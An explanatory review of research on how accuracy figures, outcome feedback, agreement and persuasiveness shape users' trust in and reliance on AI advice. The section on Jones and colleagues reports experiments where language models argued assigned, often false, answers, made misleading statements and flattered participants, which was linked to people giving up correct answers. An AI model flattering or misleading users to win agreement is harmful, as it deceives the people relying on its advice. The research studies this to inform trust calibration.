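# Performance feedback for users of AI systems: how much information supports accurate trust

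## Kinds of performance feedback and what accurate trust means

Performance feedback is any information users get about how often an AI system is right or which of its answers are right. It includes the accuracy figure on a product page, the laboratory result that confirms or refutes an AI's diagnosis, and the confidence percentage that some systems show beside an answer. People who get no such information still have to decide whether to follow the system, and they can follow wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance).

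Most of the research comes from psychology and human-computer interaction. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees what an AI system recommends, and then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure. The studies had about 309 participants on average. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, so there is little evidence about experts using AI in their own field.

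It is more or less a theorem that more feedback makes an ideal reasoner's trust more accurate. Whether it does the same for people needs testing, because the effect depends on several conditions, any of which can fail.

### The forms of feedback

| Form | Example | Where it comes from | When the user gets it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | An answer and nothing else | – | – | – |
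| General warning | "This system can make mistakes" | Developer | Before use, or beside every answer | All answers alike |
| Stated accuracy | "Right on 80% of test questions" | Developer or outside tester | Usually before use | An average over the test questions |
| Outcome feedback | "That answer was wrong" | A check against the truth | After the answer, at once or much later | One answer |
| Running total | "Right on 41 of 50 so far" | A count of outcomes | During use | All answers checked so far |
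| Confidence score | "85% likely to be right" | The AI system itself | With the answer | One answer |
| Track record by kind of question | "History 92%, arithmetic 71%" | Collected outcomes or tests | Before or during use | An average within each kind |

The forms of feedback in the table differ in several ways, including source and timing, so placing them on a single scale from no information to full information oversimplifies them. A confidence score comes from the system whose reliability is in doubt, while outcome feedback comes from a check against the truth. The confidence score also arrives while the user can still act on it, whereas outcome feedback arrives after the decision and can only help with later ones.

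Feedback also differs in grain, meaning how finely it separates one answer from another. A stated accuracy of 80% applies equally to every answer, so on its own it gives the user no reason to accept one and reject the next. The last difference is coverage, meaning which answers' outcomes the user learns. Many answers never get a verdict, and a user who hears about outcomes only when something has gone wrong will see a record much worse than the true one. Observed accuracy, which is how often the system was right on the answers whose outcomes the user saw, can therefore differ a good deal from stated accuracy, even when the stated accuracy was reported honestly.

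### When one form is richer than another

Some forms of feedback still contain more information than others in a precise sense. One form is at least as informative as another if anyone who had the first could work out the second from it, and strictly more informative if the first could not also be worked out from the second. The statistician David Blackwell gave this idea its general form in the early 1950s. As *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) states it, one dataset is more informative than another if a person could simulate the second from the first, adding noise where necessary, without knowing the underlying truth.

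A user with a complete list of outcomes can count them to get the running total. If the user also knows what kind of question each one was, they can work out a track record for each kind. They can't reconstruct the list from either summary. To get the overall accuracy from a track record by kind, the user also needs the number of questions of each kind. For example, if a system is right on 92% of history questions and 71% of arithmetic questions, its overall accuracy could be almost anything between those figures, depending on how many of each it answered.

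Other pairs of feedback types cannot be ranked by how informative they are. A user who sees only which past answers were right can't tell how confident the system was in each one, and a user who sees only confidence scores can't tell which answers were right. The average score would match the overall accuracy if the scores were trustworthy, but the user needs outcomes to check whether they are. Accuracy reported from a thousand-question test also can't be ranked against a user's own twenty outcomes. Because some pairs have no ranking, the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls Blackwell's ranking a partial order. The safe comparisons are those in which one option adds information to the other, because seeing X and Y together is always at least as informative as seeing X alone.

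Does richer feedback then lead to better decisions? For an ideal reasoner it can't lead to worse ones, on average. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 (Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s). A person who decides now must pick a single act for all the ways the evidence might have come out. A person who looks first can pick the best act for each. If g(k, j) is the contribution of act j when the evidence turns out as k, weighted by how likely that is, the result comes down to one inequality:

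Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone and thinks the AI is equally likely to be right 80% or 40% of the time. Following the AI gives an expected accuracy of 60%, the same as ignoring it. If a free test will show which accuracy the AI has, the user can follow it if it is right 80% of the time and ignore it otherwise, which raises expected accuracy to (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%. If the two possibilities were 80% and 65%, the test would add nothing, because following the AI would be better either way.

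The guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky run of verdicts can still mislead anyone. Skyrms also makes its assumptions explicit: the information costs nothing, getting it does not change the facts, and the person will revise beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, works out what happens when people's beliefs move too far or not far enough in response to new information. The numbers in the paper can be applied to AI advice. Suppose a user can ignore an answer and lose nothing, or act on it and win 20 points if it is right and lose 30 if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile only when the chance that the answer is right exceeds 60%. The user starts at 50% and so does nothing. Mildly good news should raise the belief to about 56%, which is still too low to act on. A user who overreacts and goes to 62.5%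 will act and lose almost 2 points on average each time, so this user would have been better off with no information.

Underreaction does less harm. A user whose beliefs move in the right direction but too little never does worse with some information than with none, but can do worse with more information than with less. Suppose the user's belief moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants. Coarse feedback sorts the answers into two groups. A third are certainly wrong, and the rest are right 75% of the time. For the better group, the user's belief rises to 62.5%, which is enough to act on. Finer feedback splits that group in half, into answers that are right 62.5% and 87.5% of the time, and the user's beliefs go to about 56% and 69%. The user no longer acts on the 62.5% group, although doing so would have been worthwhile, and the average gain per question falls from 5 points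 to about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves more generally that, among fixed rules for turning correct beliefs into the user's beliefs, only the rule that leaves them undistorted guarantees that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

In AI products, a developer chooses the feedback and a user acts on it. Iqbal and Rainforth study this arrangement, though their cases are ones such as clinical trials that a regulator will judge. They split the expected loss into the loss that an ideal decision maker would still suffer with the same data and the extra loss that arises because the actual decision maker follows some other rule. Richer data never raise the ideal decision maker's loss, but they can increase the extra loss by more than they reduce the ideal decision maker's.

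### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person achieve goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. For performance feedback, the most important part of trust is the user's belief about how reliable the system is, which researchers can ask users to estimate as a number.

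Reliance is a behaviour in which the user follows the system's answer. Trust and reliance often go together, but Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's actual performance. A user who believes an AI is right 90% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time, trusts it 10 percentage points too much. Measuring calibration requires both the user's estimate and the system's actual performance. Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who rated how well their own trust matched the performance of a system they had used. Those who rated the match higher also reported more reliance, but Rehman had no independent measure of the systems' performance and warns that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration.

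Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration does not imply it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its scores are useless for picking out errors. Similarly, a user who gives each answer from an 80% accurate AI an 80% chance of being right is correct about the average but cannot tell which answers to reject.

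Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both ideas to users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Without seeing the model's internal confidence, 301 participants read answers from large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers could then compare people's confidence with the model's on how far it was from the truth and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

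### How researchers measure them

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) computes it by sorting answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the ten gaps. For example, suppose there are only two groups of 50 answers. If the first group has an average confidence of 0.9 and 40 answers are right, its gap is 0.1. If the second has an average confidence of 0.6 and 30 are right, its gap is zero, and the expected calibration error is 0.05. The same calculation works for a user's own estimates, provided the user has given enough of them.

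The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Yona and colleagues simulated a system with good calibration, a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of published results. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the system would have to discard 52% of its correct answers.

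Reliance has more measures, partly because answers come in different shapes. When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A user who first estimates 40, hears 60 from the AI and settles on 50 has moved half the distance to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the user adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

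When the user picks from a list, two simple fractions are common. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right.

A finer scheme does. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the version that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, with four outcomes:

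| User's first answer | AI's answer | What the user does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise how appropriately a user relies on AI advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept their answer. Both would equal 1 for a perfect user. The ratios exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or thought the same independently. This makes "over-reliance"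 narrower than in everyday use, where it covers any wrong advice the user follows.

### Why the right rate of reliance is not enough

An example shows how much discrimination matters. An AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. The user alone is right on 60% of the questions the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong.

Suppose the user hears that the AI is 80% accurate and therefore follows it on 80 of 100 questions, chosen at random. Of the 80 answers followed, 64 are right. The user answers the other 20 questions alone and gets 12 right, for a total of 76. Following the AI every time would have given 80 right answers. Following it on exactly the 80 questions where it is right, and answering the other 20 alone, would have given 80 + 12 = 92.

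So a user can follow 80 answers and finish with 76 correct or with 92. The user who follows 80 at random gets 76, which is worse than following every answer, even though matching the rate of reliance to the AI's accuracy looks like good calibration. The usual vocabulary also describes this user poorly. They seem to have relied on the AI too little, because they did worse than the AI alone, but also too much, because they accepted 16 of its 20 wrong answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in how researchers interpret real experiments.

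Their remedy is to define reliance as the chance that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and then to separate two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. If each question in the example has two possible answers, the user and the AI disagree on 44 of them. The AI is right on 32 of those and the user on 12. They are both right on another 48, which gives

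right answers = 48 + 32 × relative AI reliance + 12 × relative self-reliance

A perfect discriminator follows the AI in 32 of the 44 disagreements and scores 92. A user who follows it in 32 chosen at random scores about 75. This user follows the AI at the ideal rate, so the whole 17-point shortfall is discrimination loss.

Real users will seldom be able to reach 92. People and AI systems often fail on the same hard questions, and if the user were right on only 30% of the AI's misses, the ceiling would drop to 86. The example also gives users no clues for spotting those misses. Still, the pattern appears in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting its recommendations on the wrong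 questions.

### The argument for richer feedback

The case for giving users more feedback can now be put as an argument with five premises:

1. The feedback fairly represents the answers still to come.
2. Users take it in.
3. Their belief about the system's reliability moves by the right amount.
4. What they do follows from what they believe.
5. They can tell which answers to accept.

If the first three hold, trust becomes more accurate. The other two are needed to turn accurate trust into good decisions, so a form of feedback may well produce accurate trust without improving decisions. At best, stated accuracy could lead the user in the example to believe that the system is right exactly 80% of the time. The sensible response would be to follow every answer and score 80, because a single average provides no information that could raise the score towards 92.

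Feedback can misrepresent how well an AI will do on a user's own questions if the test questions were easier, if the developer has since changed the system, or if only some outcomes become known. It can also be unrepresentative by chance. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer answers right out of 20 about one time in five, and a user who sees such a result has grounds to think the AI is right at most 70% of the time.

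Users need attention and memory to take in feedback, which the theorem about free information doesn't account for. Feedback that contains more information is therefore not always more useful in practice. A running total adds no information to a complete list of verdicts, in Blackwell's sense, but a user who has lost count may learn more from the total than from the list.

Ten verdicts should change a user's belief less than a thousand would, because they provide less evidence. Whitmeyer's examples show that both overreaction and underreaction can cancel the benefit of better information. Experiments can show how people actually form beliefs from a run of right and wrong answers.

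Users' beliefs about an AI system only partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of their trust in an AI system, and of their willingness to depend on it, with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Noise in the ratings may explain some of the remaining variation. Still, a change in what users believe about a system may not produce an equal change in what they do.

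Discrimination is probably the hardest condition to meet, since help that makes users follow an AI more often may do so for both right and wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that tested explanations rather than performance feedback. Participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation and 69.9% of the time when it didn't. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their reliance improved on the usual measure, but the paper cautions against concluding that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

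## How people judge an AI system when nothing tells them whether it was right

Users often see no outcomes. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of college admissions, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. A person advised by an AI system in such a case can still judge it by whether its answer matches their own and by how convincing it sounds. Both clues are reasonable, but either can stop being a sign of accuracy without the user noticing.

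### Why agreement can stand in for accuracy

A user who is usually right will agree more often with an AI that is usually right. To see how much more, take questions with two possible answers and suppose that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by the user makes a mistake by the AI no more likely. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right with probability a and the AI with probability b, then

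agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) uses this formula to work out what people can learn from agreement. A user who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80% accurate AI on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate AI on 54%. Agreement ranks the two systems correctly but underestimates the accuracy of both. Even a perfect AI would agree with this user only 70% of the time, so someone who treats the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy can never discover that an AI is better than they are. A user who is guessing learns nothing from agreement, because they will agree with any AI half the time.

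Users also learn slowly from agreement. A user would have to ask each system about 300 questions before the gap between 62% and 54% clearly exceeded what chance could produce (two standard errors).

Users can judge an AI faster if they take their own confidence into account. Suppose the same user feels sure about half the questions and is right on 90% of those, but only guesses on the rest. Agreement on the guesses doesn't help the user judge the AI. On the sure answers, the user agrees with the better AI 74% of the time and with the worse one 58% of the time. This gap is twice as wide as the gap across all questions, and about 70 sure answers, or 140 questions in all, are enough to establish it. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. In their version, when the adviser disagrees with an answer the user is 80% sure of, the user gives the adviser a 20%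 chance of being right on that question, rather than simply counting it as wrong.

People seem able to learn this way when errors are independent. In experiment 1 of Pescetelli and Yeung, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more. They then heard one of four recorded advisers, who were right 80% or 60% of the time, and could revise their answer. Only half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, yet in both groups the more accurate advisers influenced people's answers more. There was no reliable difference between the groups, although with 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. People without the tone also gave the accurate advisers higher trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

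### Why shared errors make agreement misleading

An adviser's errors are often correlated with the user's, since both may have relied on the same sources or been misled by the same detail. The table shows what happens when a user who is right on 70 of 100 questions consults three advisers. The adviser with shared errors is a scaled-up version of one that Pescetelli and Yeung used.

| Adviser | Questions the adviser gets right | Agrees with the user's 70 right answers | Agrees with the user's 30 wrong answers | Total agreement |
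|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, more accurate | 80 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Independent errors, less accurate | 60 | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Shared errors | 60 | 55 | 25 | 80 |

A user who judges the three advisers by agreement will rate the one with shared errors best, although it is right no more often than the worst. Its agreement is slight evidence that the user is wrong, because it agrees with 83% of the user's mistakes and 79% of their right answers. The most accurate adviser disagrees with 24 of the user's 30 mistakes, and a user who rates it lower for disagreeing will reject most of those corrections.

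Weighting agreement by confidence helps users judge an AI only if they feel less sure when they are wrong. If they are confident in a wrong answer and the AI makes the same mistake, the weighting makes their judgment of the AI less accurate.

### Experiments that separate agreement from accuracy

Lu and Yin tested whether people treat a model's agreement with them as a proxy for its accuracy, with models that were equally accurate but agreed with users to different degrees. In experiment 1, 301 crowd workers read profiles of people at speed-dating events and predicted, before and after seeing the model's prediction, whether each person would want to see their date again. The first 20 questions were ones that most people in a pilot with 315 others had answered confidently and in the same way. The model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, depending on the group.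 It was right on 70% of them in every group, and participants never saw the outcomes.

The last ten questions were ones that people felt unsure about, and the model now gave the same predictions to everyone. Participants who had used the high-agreement model switched to its answer more often than those who had used the low-agreement model. The difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. It appeared both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so agreement had raised reliance without helping participants tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants also judged the high-agreement model to be more accurate, competent and reliable.

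People relied least on the low-agreement model, although it could have helped them much more than the high-agreement model. The majority's answer was right on 14 of the first 20 questions. The high-agreement model always gave the majority's answer, so it repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The low-agreement model was right on those six questions, and its own six errors were on questions that most people could answer correctly without help.

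A single accuracy figure was enough to override these impressions. In experiment 2, with 466 new participants, Lu and Yin varied both the model's agreement with the majority (50% or 80%) and its accuracy (50% or 80%) on the first 20 questions. They then told participants how accurate the model had been on those questions. On the remaining questions, people relied more on the more accurate model, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and earlier agreement had no detectable overall effect.

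Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more than those who had disagreed less often, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that the participants who often disagreed had begun to doubt themselves. That would have been logical, because once users know a model's accuracy, how often they disagree with it is evidence about their own accuracy. On two-option questions, someone who agrees half the time with a model that is right 80% of the time must be right on between 30% and 70% of the questions, while someone who agrees with it 80% of the time must be right on at least 60%.

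In Experiment 3, Lu and Yin varied whether people agreed and disagreed with the model on questions they felt sure about or on ones they didn't, while trying to hold the overall level of agreement constant. The 402 participants answered 12 questions without learning the outcomes. Lu and Yin expected agreement on questions people felt sure about to raise reliance on the model and disagreement on such questions to lower it, but neither effect appeared overall. Disagreement on these questions lowered reliance only among people whose agreements with the model were also mostly on questions they felt sure about.

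The participants' own estimates suggest why. People who had agreed with the model mostly when unsure rated its accuracy lower, but they also rated their own accuracy lower, and reliance followed the difference between the two ratings. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own ability will miss the warning when the model disagrees with an answer they are confident in. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments. The groups differed in how much they agreed with the model, so the researchers analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most eight questions. Excluding people for what they did after random assignment can itself create differences between groups.

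### Does the agreement effect hold elsewhere?

People can still favor advisers who agree with them even when they learn outcomes. In experiment 2 of Pescetelli and Yeung, another 46 volunteers judged dots with advisers whose accuracy and agreement varied separately. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and another had these figures reversed. Without feedback on outcomes, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, although accuracy had a small effect on how far the advice moved their answers. When a tone marked each wrong final answer, accuracy influenced ratings more than agreement did, but participants still gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often and were moved more by their advice.

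This seems to conflict with Lu and Yin, whose participants ignored agreement once they knew the model's accuracy. The form of the feedback may explain the difference. Lu and Yin told participants how accurate one model had been overall. Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers heard a tone after individual answers and had to keep track of four advisers over more than 400 trials, so they may have relied on their impression of who usually agreed with them when they couldn't remember who had been right. The advisers also had human faces and voices, and people may respond differently to agreement from a person.

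In experiment 3, the same researchers isolated the role of confidence. The 48 people they analysed each had three advisers, who were all right about 70% of the time and agreed with them equally often overall. One adviser was more likely to agree when the participant was correct and felt sure, another when the participant was correct but felt unsure, and the third showed no such pattern. When participants were not told whether answers were right, they most trusted the adviser who tended to agree with their confident answers, though its lead over the one who tended to agree with their unsure answers was not statistically reliable. When they were told, they preferred the adviser who supported correct answers they were unsure of. That adviser is more useful, since a person who already feels sure gains little from an adviser's agreement.

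The problem can be harder to correct when people choose whom to ask. Pescetelli and Yeung also ran computer simulations in which two groups started with opposite biases and each simulated person learned whom to trust. The biases faded when they picked advisers at random, but small biases could survive when they picked the advisers they trusted most, even if they saw the true outcome 80% of the time.

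*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest reason to doubt the agreement effect. Homophily is the tendency to favour those who resemble oneself, and here the resemblance was in predictions. The analysis covered 493 online workers, who predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. On ten hard cases, the AI matched a participant's prediction nine times, five times or once. The study then measured how much participants relied on the AI in 15 further cases, with bonuses that rewarded some kinds of correct prediction more than others.

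The bonuses had no detectable effect, and agreement had little effect. Without outcomes, participants who had experienced medium agreement with the AI switched to its answer about 9 percentage points more often than those who had experienced low agreement, though the evidence for this difference was weak. High agreement brought no further increase. The difference between low and medium agreement was clearer when the researchers looked only at hard cases. More agreement also made participants more confident in their own predictions, but again only when they saw no outcomes.

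These results fit the agreement-in-confidence heuristic better than they appear to. Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were right only 45% of the time. By the formula above, agreement with someone who is right about half the time carries almost no information about accuracy. Participants had also read that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it. People may therefore use agreement less when they know they are guessing, which would be sensible, but a study with one kind of case and a small bonus cannot establish that they do.

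Agreement within an AI system can also sway people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged used-car prices with a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the technical specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched. Participants still followed its advice more often when they were shown that the assessments matched, while showing them a mismatch had no effect.

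### How convincing an answer sounds

A chatbot gives reasons along with its answer, so a user could in principle judge its reliability from the quality of its arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

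The design kept participants from judging an adviser by how often it agreed with them. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly and two that they had answered confidently but wrongly. An adviser that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and an adviser that was always wrong did the opposite. Both therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice. Participants who weren't told the outcomes could judge whether the adviser was right only from the conversations themselves.

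The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Outcomes shown | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
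| 3 | Language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 adults) | Language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants did not see outcomes, the model's record made no difference to how often they switched answers. Experiment 2 alone would leave some doubt, because its fifth question was one that participants felt least sure about. Almost 90% of them switched in every group, which left little room for a difference to show. Experiment 3 instead ended on the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Far fewer people switched: 48% with the model that had always been wrong and 38% with the one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance. Experiment 3 also assigned people at random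 to see outcomes or not, whereas experiments 1 and 2 had taken place at different times.

When people saw outcomes, they did distinguish the two models. On the fifth question of experiment 3, the model that had been right four times persuaded 67% of participants, and the other persuaded 21%. But the model was wrong on that question whatever its record, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct answer. Among people who talked to the model with the perfect record but saw no outcomes, 38% did so. Seeing outcomes brought people's trust closer to the model's record but made them more likely to accept its first mistake.

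Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that experience can mostly only reduce it. Experiment 4 supports this, since 83% of the people who disagreed with the model in the first conversation were persuaded by it. Yet the rise from 38% to 67% suggests that a good record can increase reliance when people are confident in their own answer and so are harder to persuade.

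#### What the conversation added

In experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of participants on the fifth question, while conversations persuaded 42%. When participants saw outcomes, a good record made both hints and conversations more persuasive, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two effects. People seem to have learned from the outcomes that the source was worth following. Conversation made the model more persuasive overall, but it did not help people work out whether the model was reliable.

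To see what made a conversation persuasive, Jones and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the persuading model flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after controlling for how the participant had begun. Misleading statements were also associated with success, although human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Mathematical arguments were more common when the model defended a true answer, but they showed no clear link with success. These correlations don't prove that flattery changed anyone's mind, but they suggest that persuasiveness is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

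Human advisers were less persuasive than the language model. In experiment 4, the researchers recruited adults online and paired some of them with another participant, who argued for an assigned answer just as the model did. People finished with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of conversations with a human. A perfect record also made the model far more persuasive, but the human advisers' rates of 51% and 45% did not differ reliably.

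One likely reason is that the human advisers often gave bad arguments for correct answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5% for the model. A participant who hears a muddled explanation and then learns that the answer was right may think the adviser was lucky. The human advisers were participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the experiment does not show that people prefer a chatbot to an expert.

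#### Whether true claims have an advantage

People had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In experiment 2, among participants who disagreed with the model in the first conversation, the model persuaded 88% when it argued for the true answer and 54% when it argued for the false one. The model had no track record at that point, so the difference must have come from the question or the argument. Experiment 1 found a similar but less certain gap, 81% against 61%. In the experiment 3 conversations without outcomes, the gap almost disappeared, at 65% against 59%.

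Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which truth and record were unrelated, and found that the persuasive advantage of true claims over false ones depended on the participant's confidence. When people were 50% confident in their first answer, the model was about equally persuasive for both. At 90% confidence, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were right were harder to mislead when they were more confident. Hints showed no such advantage, which suggests that people needed to hear an argument to find fault with it. Some of the advantage may also have come from the model giving up, which it did almost only when it had to defend a false answer.

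This offers limited protection because people tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and in these experiments 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Resisting a false claim also did not make people warier of its source. Over the first four conversations of experiment 2, the model that was always wrong persuaded 53% of the people who disagreed with it, and the model that was always right persuaded 83%. By the fifth conversation the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. When participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a seven-point scale, they gave the always-right model 3.0 and both of the others 4.0, but this difference had no visible effect on what they did.

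#### How far the results reach

The participants in experiments 1 to 3 were psychology students at one American university who talked to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and a broader group of adults, but everyone in it saw outcomes. The central finding, that people cannot tell a good record from a bad one without outcomes, therefore comes only from students using the older model. The two models also argued somewhat differently, with GPT-4.5 flattering people in 40% of conversations on comparable questions and GPT-5 in 8%.

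Five short conversations are also very different from months of use, during which a user might catch contradictions or get used to following the advice. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to argue hard or think for long.

The most important difference from ordinary use is that the model was instructed to persuade. The researchers explicitly allowed it to make false statements in support of its assigned answer, whereas an ordinary assistant usually makes mistakes without trying to mislead and may admit that it is unsure. An ordinary assistant's errors could therefore be easier to notice, though they could also be harder, because an honest mistake may come with a coherent explanation. However, the experiments compared a model that was always right with one that was always wrong. If people miss a difference that large, they are unlikely to notice,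 in similar conditions, that one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%.

### Why an earlier study found learning without outcomes

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people could learn how good an adviser was without seeing outcomes. As Jones and colleagues describe the study, participants estimated the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution. Advisers gave their own best estimate and a range of possible years. Such advice can reveal how much an adviser knows. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. An estimate of 1450 for the constitution is absurd even to someone who doesn't know the date. An estimate of 1778 is only nine years off and may fit what the participant half remembers about the period.

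A two-option question removes most of these clues. A wrong choice between two plausible options can't be wildly off in the way a wrong number can. Jones and colleagues also selected questions that people found difficult and answered correctly only about half the time, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. Their advisers gave no ranges. Unlike an adviser that gives only a number, a language model could also explain an implausible answer in a way that made it sound reasonable.

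Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also had fewer encounters with the adviser than those in the dot experiments. Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers met each adviser about 100 times, and the advisers' agreement with them was a clue to accuracy. Jones and colleagues' participants had four conversations before the final one, with agreement balanced so that it gave no such clue. The studies are therefore compatible. People can learn about an adviser without seeing outcomes when its answers can be visibly far off, or when they are often right themselves and the adviser's errors are independent of theirs. Neither condition holds for a user who asks a chatbot to choose between two unfamiliar options.

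## Telling users one overall accuracy figure

A developer can correct some mistaken impressions by telling users how reliable the system is, without showing them any outcomes. The weakest way to do this is a general warning. In 2025, for example, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps all displayed a short notice that the system can make mistakes and that users should check its answers.

A notice that an AI system can make mistakes gives users almost no information about its reliability, because it is equally true of a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time. Only users who thought the system was infallible have reason to revise their estimate. The notice may still work as a reminder, since people who know that a chatbot can be wrong don't always keep this in mind while reading a fluent answer. But it appears beside both right and wrong answers, so any extra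 caution will probably apply to both.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, came close to testing the effect of adding a number to a general warning. Seventy adults at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images with the help of an automated detector. The researchers told everyone that the detector was not perfect, and also told one of two randomly assigned groups how often to expect false alarms. That group reported more trust in the detector, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

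Disclosing an error rate therefore seems to have raised trust. Whether it made trust more accurate is unclear, because the questionnaire measured how much participants trusted the detector, not how often they thought it was right. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the general warning, since everyone heard it.

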